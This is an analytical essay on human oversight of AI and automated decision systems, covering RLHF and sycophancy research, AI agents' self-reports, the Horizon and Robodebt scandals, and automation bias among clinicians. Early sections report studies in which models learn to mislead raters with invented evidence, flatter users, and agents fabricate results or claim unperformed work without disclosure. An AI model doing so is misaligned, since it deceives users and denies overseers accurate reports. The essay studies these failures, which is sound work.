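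Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested the more worrying prediction, about hidden flaws, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method just described. They gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems. RLHF led people to accept more of the model's answers but did not generally make those answers more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. In some cases the model had learned to support a wrong answer with selected or invented evidence.

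The experiment limited raters' time, and they would have caught more with a whole afternoon. But a caseworker with a daily target works under conditions closer to those in the experiment.

### Sycophancy outside the laboratory

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI had released the update after it did well in standard tests and trials with users, even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. Users then publicly posted examples of the flattery, so OpenAI learned of the problem quickly. A model that slightly favoured a caseworker's first impression would not have produced such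 obvious examples.

Users may prefer AI systems that agree with them too readily. Myra Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. A developer that relied on satisfaction scores would therefore have a reason to keep the sycophantic version.

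Anthropic has looked for related effects in real use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, used an AI classifier to search about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, for any that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. The classifier found a severe potential to distort beliefs in roughly one in 1,300, often because Claude had confirmed a doubtful theory with great confidence. At that rate, an assistant with a million conversations a day would have more than 700 such conversations daily. Users tended to rate the problematic conversations more favourably than others. The figure counts conversations that the classifier flagged as risky, and the researchers usually could not see what the users went on to believe.

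Mitchell and colleagues draw on both lines of research to argue that interactions people find helpful can still weaken the scepticism that oversight needs. This is plausible for officials, but the evidence comes from personal quarrels and consumer chats. Asylum officials do not chat with the summarising tool, so there is less opportunity for sycophancy. The risk is higher with the policy search tool, which has a chat interface. An official who asks it for evidence that a region is safe may get a selection that favours that conclusion, even if every item is accurate.

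### Agents that report on their own work

An AI agent usually finishes a task with a report on what it did. For a busy user, this report may be the only account of the work. If the agent could not open a file and guessed its contents, the user will know only if the agent discloses this in the report. The rating problem applies here too, because a report of success is likely to please the user more than a report of failure.

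Errors can occur before an agent writes its report. Mitchell and colleagues describe research on agents that call tools that do not exist, call real tools with the wrong settings or misstate what a tool returned. One study they cite found that training models to reason better made such errors more common. When several agents share a task, one may also fail to pass on information that another needs, so the agent that writes the final report may lack the information to describe the failure.

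Dadi Guo and colleagues studied concealment directly in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025). They gave agents built on 11 models 200 tasks that had something wrong with them, such as a broken tool or a missing source. The agents typically guessed a result, substituted a different source or fabricated a file, without telling the user. Instructing them not to do this helped only a little. Because the tasks were designed to go wrong, the study is good evidence of how agents respond to obstacles, but not of how often users receive false reports.

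OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a report on safety tests published with the model in August 2025, gives figures for both situations. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about images, its earlier model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-5. In conversations resembling ordinary use, OpenAI monitored the models' reasoning and flagged deception, such as claiming to have done work they had not done, in 4.8 per cent of o3's responses and 2.1 per cent of GPT-5's.

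Those are a developer's measurements of its own products, and newer models have since replaced both. They still show that the rate depends on the situation, since GPT-5 was about four times as likely to mislead when something essential was missing as it was in ordinary use. An operator who tests an agent only on tasks it can complete will therefore underestimate how often its reports are false when it fails.

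### Compared with human staff

Defenders of AI reports reply that human staff also shorten reports, flatter their managers and conceal information. The economist Canice Prendergast analysed this flattery in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993). If a manager can judge a subordinate's work only by comparing it with her own opinion, the subordinate has a reason to report what he thinks she believes. Essentially the same problem arises when AI systems are trained on human ratings, but it existed in workplaces long before reward models.

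People have also distorted the Home Office evidence. The evaluation found that 42 per cent of surveyed officials thought a summary gave them the right *amount* of information. Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system* reported that less than half said it gave them the *correct* information, which is a much more damaging claim.

Asylum decisions were also poor before the summarising tool went into general use. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of asylum casework*, found that the main decision-making units had missed their quality targets for more than two years, and that managers emphasised productivity over quality. A hostile commentary on the same inspection, therandomarchivist's *The UK Home Office Asylum Machine Is Moving Faster*, reports that internal reviewers sampled 47 decisions to grant asylum from August and September 2025 and judged that 37 lacked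 sufficient evidence. Inspectors also found interviews in which officials had asked applicants to limit their answers and had not properly explored important facts, and no summary by a person or an AI can recover what applicants were not allowed to say.

Those figures concern interviews and decisions, so they can't show whether an official would summarise a transcript better than the tool does. The pilot didn't test this either, because its comparison group worked from the transcripts without summaries. The few direct comparisons made elsewhere have had mixed results. Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI and expert summaries of the same medical studies and found that the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the AI versions. In *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization*, Dave Van Veen and colleagues (2024) had physicians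 compare summaries of clinical documents such as radiology reports. The physicians rated the best model's summary as equal to the expert's in 45 per cent of cases and better in 36 per cent.

One difference between the two studies is that Van Veen and colleagues had adapted their models to the task. Most of their documents were also much shorter than a 50-page interview. The Home Office could settle the question for its own tool by having experienced officials summarise 200 transcripts and asking specialists to check the officials' and the tool's summaries for omissions, without knowing which were which.

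Defenders also point out that models are improving. The fall from o3 to GPT-5 supports them, but the finding that newer models overgeneralised more suggests that progress on one kind of error may not extend to another. Institutions can also miss out on improvements by keeping an old model. The Home Office reportedly still uses GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

A further suggestion is to ask the model for its sources. This works well for catching invented or altered statements, since an official can open page 31 of a transcript and check whether the claimant said what the summary attributes to her. References are less useful for catching omissions because nothing in the summary points to the missing page. They can also give users false confidence. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

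Even if AI summaries are no worse than human ones on average, their errors may be distributed differently. One official may tend to overlook dates and another to confuse relatives' names, but each affects only the claimants whose cases they handle. If a single tool tends to merge repeated events, it will do so in cases across the country, mainly harming claimants who suffered the same thing more than once. The tool's error is easier to fix than the habits of hundreds of officials because the developer can correct it for everyone at once. But someone has to compare enough summaries with their transcripts to notice it.

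## The view that operators and developers control what is known

Evidence of faults in an AI system usually goes to people who have a stake in it because they built it, bought it or promised savings from it. Critics who focus on institutions argue that these people decide which faults anyone else hears about, so an institution might never learn that its system was failing, even if the reviewer was alert and the AI's reports were honest. The critics base their argument on older theories about how organisations handle information and on two public scandals, though the software in those scandals was not AI in today's sense.

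### How doubt disappears on the way up

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon used the term *uncertainty absorption* for what happens when someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion. For example, a manager reads 200 complaints about a computer system, decides that most of them come from poorly trained staff, and tells her director that the system works but staff need training. The director never sees the complaints, so he can judge the conclusion only by how much he trusts the manager. March and Simon pointed out that this gives a lot of influence to whoever summarises the evidence.

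Doubt can disappear as reports move up an organisation, even if everyone is honest. Suppose an engineer is 80 per cent sure that a fault affects only one version of a program, and reports that it does. His manager is 80 per cent sure that no office uses that version, and reports that the fault is confined to unused software. Her director is 80 per cent sure that the program's other safeguards work, and tells the minister that there is no risk to claimants. If the three judgements are independent, the chance that all are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent, but nobody has told the minister about any doubt.

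Experts themselves also leave out doubts. According to *Communicating Uncertainty* in Issues in Science and Technology, some feel that putting a number on their uncertainty would suggest more precision than they have. Decision-makers then have to guess how strong the evidence is.

### Subordinates who agree with the boss

A subordinate's wish to please can also distort a report, even when the manager wants the truth. Prendergast's model of flattery shows how this happens when the manager can judge the subordinate's work only against her own opinion. The blog post *Why Yes Men* sets out the basic version, in which both people estimate some number, such as how many of 1,000 claims a system gets wrong. The subordinate's estimate improves with effort, the manager's is rougher, and she rewards him more the closer his estimate is to hers.

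This works well if he doesn't know what she thinks, because both are aiming at the truth and his honest estimate is also his best guess at hers. But suppose he estimates 80 errors from his checks and has heard her mention 20. If he thinks the two figures are equally good guides to the number she will compare his with, he will report 50. She then misses part of what he found, and may take his report as support for her view that the system is fairly reliable.

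A firm can reduce this problem by making pay depend less on such comparisons, but then its staff have less reason to work hard. Prendergast shows that some firms do better by accepting less effort to keep their staff honest. The problem would disappear if the manager could compare the report with the truth, so it is worst where errors are hard to detect.

Advisers may slant their advice even if they don't want to match a superior's opinion. In Che, Dessein and Kartik's *Pandering to Persuade* (2013), an adviser and a decision-maker agree about which project is better, but the adviser doesn't care what the decision-maker would gain by rejecting them all. The adviser tends to recommend whichever project will look convincing, sometimes when another would be better for both of them.

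### Why silence ought to be bad news

Economists have a more hopeful theory about what organisations tell outsiders. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that a seller who can prove a product's quality will usually do so, because buyers will assume the worst about a seller who keeps quiet.

Suppose five developers have tested their systems and found error rates of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 per cent. They can publish their results or stay silent, but cannot lie. If all stay silent, buyers assume the average, 3 per cent, so the developers with rates of 1 and 2 per cent publish to look better. Buyers can then work out that the silent developers average 4 per cent, so the developer with 3 per cent publishes too. The remaining two average 4.5 per cent, so the developer with 4 per cent also publishes. Only the developer with 5 per cent stays silent, and buyers can infer its rate, even though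 no law required anyone to disclose.

The argument assumes that buyers know every developer has tested. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when buyers don't know this, developers with bad results can gain by staying silent. Suppose there are 100 developers, 20 at each of the five error rates, and only half of each group has tested. The 30 who find rates of 1, 2 or 3 per cent publish. The 20 who find 4 or 5 per cent keep quiet, and buyers can't distinguish them from the 50 who have nothing to publish. The 70 silent developers have an average error rate of about 3.4 per cent. A developer with a rate of 4 per cent therefore looks better by staying silent, so disclosure stops at 3 per cent.

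IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* describes a regulator's review of 23 Australian government agencies whose governing laws allow them to automate decisions. Four disclosed that they did so, nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten didn't mention it. Some of the other 19 may not automate any decisions, but an outsider can't tell which.

Buyers may also fail to draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate.

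Senders revealed good numbers and withheld bad ones. When receivers saw nothing, many guessed too high. Senders predicted this fairly accurately, and those who expected more trusting receivers withheld more. The mistake persisted unless receivers repeatedly learned the true numbers after guessing. An institution that seldom observes the outcomes of its decisions doesn't get this feedback. In the 2015 version of the study, Jin and colleagues found that telling receivers how often senders disclosed each number improved their guesses. Separate evidence addresses whether AI developers disclose faults in practice.

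### The Post Office and Horizon

Horizon was an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to Britain's Post Office, which began installing it in branches in 1999. Most branches were run by self-employed subpostmasters, who were liable for losses they had caused. Faults in Horizon sometimes made it look as if money was missing, and the Post Office treated these shortfalls as real debts or as theft. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015. The Post Office brought most of the cases itself.

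Fujitsu's engineers kept an internal log of known errors. In January 2024, Fujitsu's European director, Paul Patterson, told the public inquiry that bugs had been well known to all parties since Horizon was introduced. In 2010, staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office met to discuss a bug that had affected about 60 branches. The note of the meeting included a warning that wider knowledge of the bug could damage branches' confidence in Horizon and affect legal cases in progress. That autumn, a court jailed Seema Misra, a subpostmaster who was pregnant, for theft. Nobody had told her lawyers about the bug. Fujitsu staff could also alter branch accounts remotely, but the Post Office denied this for years.

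A rule of evidence made this silence more damaging. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial in England and Wales had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, which considered it unworkable, and courts returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. A subpostmaster could in principle produce such evidence, but most of it was in Fujitsu's log. Under the presumption, a court treated silence about faults as good news, although by Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning it should be treated as bad news.

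Several signals could have led to a correction. Subpostmasters rang the helpline about shortfalls they couldn't explain, and many later testified that staff had told them nobody else had the problem. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, rang 91 times. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000, and in 2007 a judge found that the losses were real. The legal costs bankrupted him. He is now suing the Post Office and Fujitsu, according to Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026*.

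Later warnings came from people the Post Office had hired. In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising it, concluded that a Fujitsu engineer who gave expert evidence for the prosecution had known of bugs and not mentioned them. The Post Office brought few prosecutions after that, but the Court of Appeal did not learn of Clarke's advice until 2020. In 2015 the Post Office ended the work of Second Sight, the forensic accountants it had hired to investigate subpostmasters' complaints.

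The record came out because 555 subpostmasters sued. Their lawyers obtained the error log, and in 2019 the High Court found that the original version of Horizon was not remotely robust. In 2021, the Court of Appeal held that the Post Office had in effect made defendants prove that a shortfall was not a real loss.

The division of responsibility made the faults easier to hide. BTW Media's *Fujitsu Horizon and the supplier record behind a public accounting scandal* notes that Fujitsu did not prosecute subpostmasters but controlled technical evidence that the prosecutions depended on. So the developer knew most about the bugs, while the operator decided whom to accuse and what to tell the courts.

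The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has not yet published its full findings on who was to blame. Its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, released the first of six volumes in July 2025. The inquiry's *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) summarises its findings on compensation and on the human impact, which Williams calls "disastrous". He found that Post Office managers should have known Horizon was faulty while they maintained that it was accurate, and that there is a "real possibility" that 13 people took their own lives because of what happened to them. TechMarketView (2025) quotes him describing "wholly unacceptable behaviour" by individuals and by the Post Office and Fujitsu as institutions. The Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, responded that the Post Office "did not listen to postmasters". By the end of September 2026, more than 14,000 people had received a total of over £1.7 billion in compensation,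 according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used data matching and simple arithmetic to recover benefits that the government believed it had overpaid. The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for its policy. Planners projected 866,857 reviews and savings of about A$1 billion.

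The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to explain the difference. If they did not, the department demanded repayment.

For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging her annual income of A$26,000 would assign A$1,000 to every fortnight. She would appear to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits, even though the tax record and her own reports were both correct.

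Social Services had legal advice from 2014 that using averages in this way might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, the minister, Scott Morrison, received a brief that acknowledged the need for legislation. But the proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined how this happened. The commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had deliberately misled Social Services officials by telling them that the scheme would not involve averaging. Some of those officials knew by the time of the Cabinet meeting that it would, and had come to accept, or at least stopped resisting, the argument that averaging was lawful if people could dispute a debt first. The committee was dealing with 51 proposals from this one portfolio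 and worked mainly from short summaries.

A Royal Commission reported in 2023 that Morrison wanted to avoid new legislation and that this led some officials to find a dishonest way to do without it. Morrison denied saying he wanted to avoid it, and the anti-corruption commission believed him, noting that none of the officials who gave evidence had heard it from him. If that is right, some officials may have conformed to an opinion their minister never expressed. A subordinate in Prendergast's model could do the same if he misread his manager.

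The people who received the letters were the next source of information that could correct the scheme. A Russian-language report, SBS's *Отчет Королевской комиссии по схеме Robodebt*, describes a widow who received a demand for A$3,000. She tried to reach a legal centre, gave up because of the waiting list, and borrowed the money to pay. Each such payment made the debt look real. The government sought unlawful debts from nearly 500,000 people, including her. Some people appealed, and in 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the appeals tribunal, ruled repeatedly that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government did not appeal to a higher level, where the rulings would have become public.

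By the end of 2016, critics in the press were questioning the scheme's accuracy and legality. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry in January 2017. Officials at Social Services then asked a department lawyer whether averaging was lawful as a "last resort" when no other information was available. She answered yes in a few sentences and said she was advising "on a general basis" without details of the information used. The Royal Commission found that the advice was wrong and that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it.

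After reading the outline of the Ombudsman's report, one Human Services official told colleagues they could "effectively co-write the report", because the Ombudsman's staff were short of time and would paste in suggested wording. Another warned against words like "improve", which would suggest that something was wrong with the system.

When the Ombudsman asked for legal advice on averaging, Social Services left out the 2014 advice. It sent that advice, with an explanation, after the Ombudsman's office asked for it specifically. In a first draft of the explanation, the department admitted that it was "unclear" whether officials had misunderstood the early proposal or Human Services had later changed it. In the final version, it said that Human Services had listened to the concerns and adjusted the scheme. The change came from a manager with no personal knowledge of what had happened. The anti-corruption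 commission found that Serena Wilson, the senior official who approved the response, knew it was misleading and intended to mislead the Ombudsman.

However, the Ombudsman's lawyers described the averaging accurately in a draft appendix dated March 2017 and concluded that the law did not authorise it. Somebody removed the appendix before publication, and the commission found no explanation for this. In April the Ombudsman reported that the scheme complied with the law, and the scheme resumed. Social Services distorted what it told the Ombudsman, but the Ombudsman's office also failed to report what its lawyers had concluded.

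More warnings followed. The Royal Commission found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services, had told the consultancy PwC not to deliver a nearly finished report on the scheme. PwC produced no document recording such an instruction, and the anti-corruption commission cleared her of corrupt conduct. In 2018 an outside law firm gave Social Services draft advice that the averaging was unlawful, and the department left the advice unfinished. The scheme ended only after the government's chief legal adviser reached a similar conclusion in September 2019. The government then cancelled the debts and promised to repay the money.

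The Mandarin's *Government's 'anti-welfare' robodebt scheme rooted in wicked issues over frank advice* reports that the Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Royal Commission referred six people to the anti-corruption commission, which found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, had not. It did not refer anyone for prosecution, because key admissions made to the commission could not be used in a criminal trial.

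The two inquiries differ on how much deliberate concealment there was, but the institutional argument holds even if there was little. The anti-corruption commission attributed Withnell's conduct partly to ignorance of social security law in his department, an unrealistic timetable and unreasonable pressure from a superior. Those conditions would also have discouraged an honest official from raising a problem.

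### Reasons to filter

Organisations also have good reasons to hold information back. A developer that publishes a security flaw before fixing it helps attackers. A benefits file may contain medical details that the claimant never agreed to share. Suppliers would be reluctant to document their systems fully if rivals could read the documents. A false alarm about a working system could lead staff to stop using it.

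Bodies that investigate concealment also withhold information. Australia's anti-corruption commission heard its Robodebt witnesses in private. Australian law normally requires this, partly because the commission can compel answers without the protections of a trial. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* counters that a state commission in New South Wales has long held public hearings and that courts still convicted some of the people it examined. The Horizon inquiry must warn those it intends to criticise and consider their responses before it publishes. The July 2026 *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* said that this process had begun but that the remaining five volumes were months from completion. The procedure is fair to those people, but it delays lessons that other institutions could use.

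The strength of these reasons depends on who applies them. Freedom of information law lets outsiders ask for documents, but the agency that the documents might embarrass handles the request. IDM's *Federal FOI Administration Fails Pro-Disclosure Test* describes an audit of three Australian departments. One had consulted its minister's office on 82 of 197 sampled requests, although the law makes no provision for this. None of the three had kept the records needed to tell whether such consultations changed a decision.

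The volume of information is a further reason to filter. Suppose a helpline receives 10,000 calls a year, of which 100 concern real faults. Reading every call record, at ten minutes each, would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. A director who received all the records would probably miss the 100 that mattered. Somebody has to sort them first, and the people who know the system best usually work for its operator or developer.

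Supporters of operators can add that Horizon and Robodebt are famous because they went so badly wrong. The two cases can't show how often organisations hide faults, since nobody counts the faults that organisations report and fix without a scandal. Both also came to light, Horizon after about twenty years and Robodebt after about four. But by then people had gone to prison or borrowed money to pay false debts. Any similar cases that never came to light would also go uncounted.

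The anti-corruption commission accepted that ministers could not have read everything. The Cabinet committee met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks, and its members usually paid little attention to the documents attached to the summaries. The commission's main suggestion for preventing a repeat is to attach an independent lawyer's written opinion to each proposal of this kind. Ministers might not read the opinion either, but the requirement would still help because officials could not submit a proposal until somebody outside the department had confirmed that it was lawful.

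## Do reviewers catch AI errors?

People who favor deferring to the AI expect reviewers to change more of its right answers to wrong ones than they correct, while critics of human review expect them to correct very few of its mistakes. Experiments can test both claims because the researchers know the correct answer to every case. But a finding that people decide better with AI than without it doesn't show how often they notice its mistakes. A radiologist whose AI is usually right can become much more accurate and still accept nearly all of its wrong answers.

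### What the pooled experiments found

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision. To compare studies that used different scales, they calculated Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.

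People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74 per cent of people without it. But the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. It did 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger, and 0.46 better than people alone where people were stronger.

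In one of the pooled studies, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, while the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time. When the task was identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI, which again scored 73 per cent alone. People judging the hotel reviews must have overruled the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, since they ended up less accurate than it was. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it.

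Few of those experiments used generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the 2024 analysis for generative systems, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone, and in these, people with AI did 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures may contain errors, but it is reassuring that the findings agree with the 2024 analysis.

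Both analyses support deferring to the AI, at least where it is more accurate. Neither shows how many AI errors reviewers caught, because a net score combines the errors they caught with the correct answers they wrongly changed.

### Planted errors

Some researchers plant errors in an AI's output so that there are enough to measure how often reviewers catch them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that did this in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into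 the recommendations for three of the cases.

Graders scored each physician's reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. Scores averaged 84.9 per cent with sound advice and 73.3 per cent with flawed advice, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with sound advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice.

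Half of the advice in the flawed group was correct. If the planted errors lowered accuracy only in the cases that contained them, physicians must have made the right diagnosis in about 62 per cent of those cases. Some of these correct diagnoses came from physicians who never saw the error, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT. If those who didn't consult it were as accurate as the group given sound advice, those who did were right in roughly half of the flawed cases.

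The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune to bad AI advice. It doesn't show that the advice changed their minds, because they recorded no diagnosis beforehand and no group worked without AI. Part of the gap may reflect help that the other group received. There is separate evidence of harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below what people achieved unaided. An experiment by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), summarised by Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) in *AI Consilium*, found that systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

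Warnings about particular cases may work better than general training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained planted errors. One group also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 points higher (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings were averaged from three other AI models, so this safeguard depends on how well those models recognise ChatGPT's mistakes.

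The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did much worse when AI suggestions were wrong. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 19.8 per cent of the time and very experienced radiologists 45.5 per cent. When it was correct, both groups were right about 80 per cent of the time.

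Planted errors allow a controlled comparison, but hospitals would be unlikely to keep an AI that was wrong in 30 or 50 per cent of cases. Researchers also choose which mistakes to plant. They may put them in easy cases that a competent doctor would have got right alone, whereas a real AI may fail mostly on cases that doctors also find hard.

### Errors the AI made itself

Three studies from 2026 used working systems and did not alter their mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. For every question, they chose an answer, saw the AI's answer with passages from guidelines or textbooks, judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer, and could then change their own. The invitation did not mention that some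 of the AI's answers were wrong, and nobody told the physicians afterwards which ones were.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent across 736 decisions. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 of these.

When physicians thought that at least one cited passage supported the AI's wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 decisions, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support. A passage may have discussed the right disease without establishing the answer. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the questions with convincing citations may also have been harder. Even so, the result casts doubt on the idea that readers who have sources will use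 them to catch mistakes.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images. The experts repeated the task two weeks later while seeing an AI's estimates. About half of those estimates were highly accurate and the rest had substantial errors. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, the minimum that one kind of DNA test requires.

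In 38 of the 560 assisted readings, or about 7 per cent, an expert who had been right without the AI followed it to a wrong answer. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong followed it to a right one. By this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good, although the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average with its help. A ten-second countdown did not make the harmful changes more common, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth.

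On average, the experts' final estimates gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44 and their own earlier estimate a weight of 0.55, so they were not simply copying the AI. An expert who first said 20 per cent and then saw an AI estimate of 40 would tend to finish near 30, on the wrong side of the threshold. Averaging the two estimates is a reasonable way to use advice from a colleague who is about as accurate, but here it was enough to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

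Some of the 38 changes might have happened without any AI. People who estimate the same image twice seldom give the same number, and an estimate near 25 per cent can easily cross that threshold the second time. No group repeated the task unaided, so the study can't separate these changes from those the AI caused.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable figure. Eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 lung cases with and without the AI, in random order and at least four weeks apart, which gave 5,264 pairs of readings. Accuracy was 83.2 per cent without the AI and 91.7 per cent with it. In just 12 pairs (0.2 per cent), the pathologist was right without the AI but adopted its wrong answer when using it.

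However, the AI was wrong in only 120 readings. The pathologists reached the right diagnosis in 26 of these and gave the AI's wrong answer in 93. All eight pathologists saw the same cases, so the 120 readings probably came from only 15 cases, a small sample for estimating how pathologists respond to errors.

### Why one figure is 7 per cent and another 0.2 per cent

Both percentages are shares of all assisted readings, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Wrong advice overturns a right judgement in *w* × *h* × *o* of all assisted readings, where *w* is how often the AI is wrong, *h* is how often the person would have been right in those cases, and *o* is how often the person then gives up the right answer.

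In the skin study, the published counts imply that the AI was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions. The physicians had initially been right in 48 of those 92 and gave up their correct answer in 17, or 2.3 per cent of all decisions. In the lung trial, the AI erred in 120 readings. The pathologists' unaided diagnosis was also wrong in at least 81 of these, so it was right in at most 39. They lost at least 12 of those correct diagnoses, or at least 31 per cent.

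| Study | AI wrong | Right judgements overturned, as a share of all assisted readings | Right judgements overturned, as a share of those facing a wrong AI | AI errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, lung pathology | 2.3% | 0.2% | At least 31% | 22% |
| Chanda and colleagues, skin conditions | 12.5% | 2.3% | 35% | 34% |
| Rosbach and colleagues, tumour cells | About half of estimates had substantial errors | 7% | Not reported | Not reported |

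The lung pathologists therefore seem to have been no better at resisting wrong advice than the physicians in the skin study. Wrong advice harmed their decisions less often mainly because their AI erred less often and because they would usually have been wrong in the same cases without it. The 0.2 per cent figure is relevant to a patient choosing a hospital, but an institution that counts on its reviewers to stop AI errors will learn more from the share of errors they caught, which was between a fifth and a third (last column).

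In the lung trial, pathologists and the AI also tended to be wrong on the same cases. Pathologists working alone were wrong in about 17 per cent of all readings. If their errors had been independent of the AI's, they would have been wrong in about 20 of the 120 readings where the AI failed, but they were wrong in at least 81. Such reviewers therefore protect against AI errors much less than would be expected from their accuracy alone.

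A low figure on one task may not hold for another, even with the same system. The trial with pathologists did not include predicting whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. In a separate study of hospital patients, the lung AI predicted such spread in 95 of 300 patients who did not have it.

The studies also differ in when people formed their own view. Physicians in the skin study gave their own answer moments before seeing the AI's, which may have made them readier to defend it. The tumour-cell experts had given theirs two weeks earlier, and half of the pathologists in the lung trial read the cases with the AI first. In hospitals, the AI's answer may already be on the screen when the doctor opens the case. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first, so the skin study may overstate how well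 physicians resist AI errors in practice.

### Correct advice that people reject

Reviewers can also do harm by ignoring correct AI advice. In the lung trial, the AI's answer was correct in 97.7 per cent of readings, six percentage points more than the pathologists achieved with its help. About 340 of their roughly 440 remaining errors came in readings where the AI had shown them the correct diagnosis. By comparison, wrong advice led them to change a correct diagnosis 12 times.

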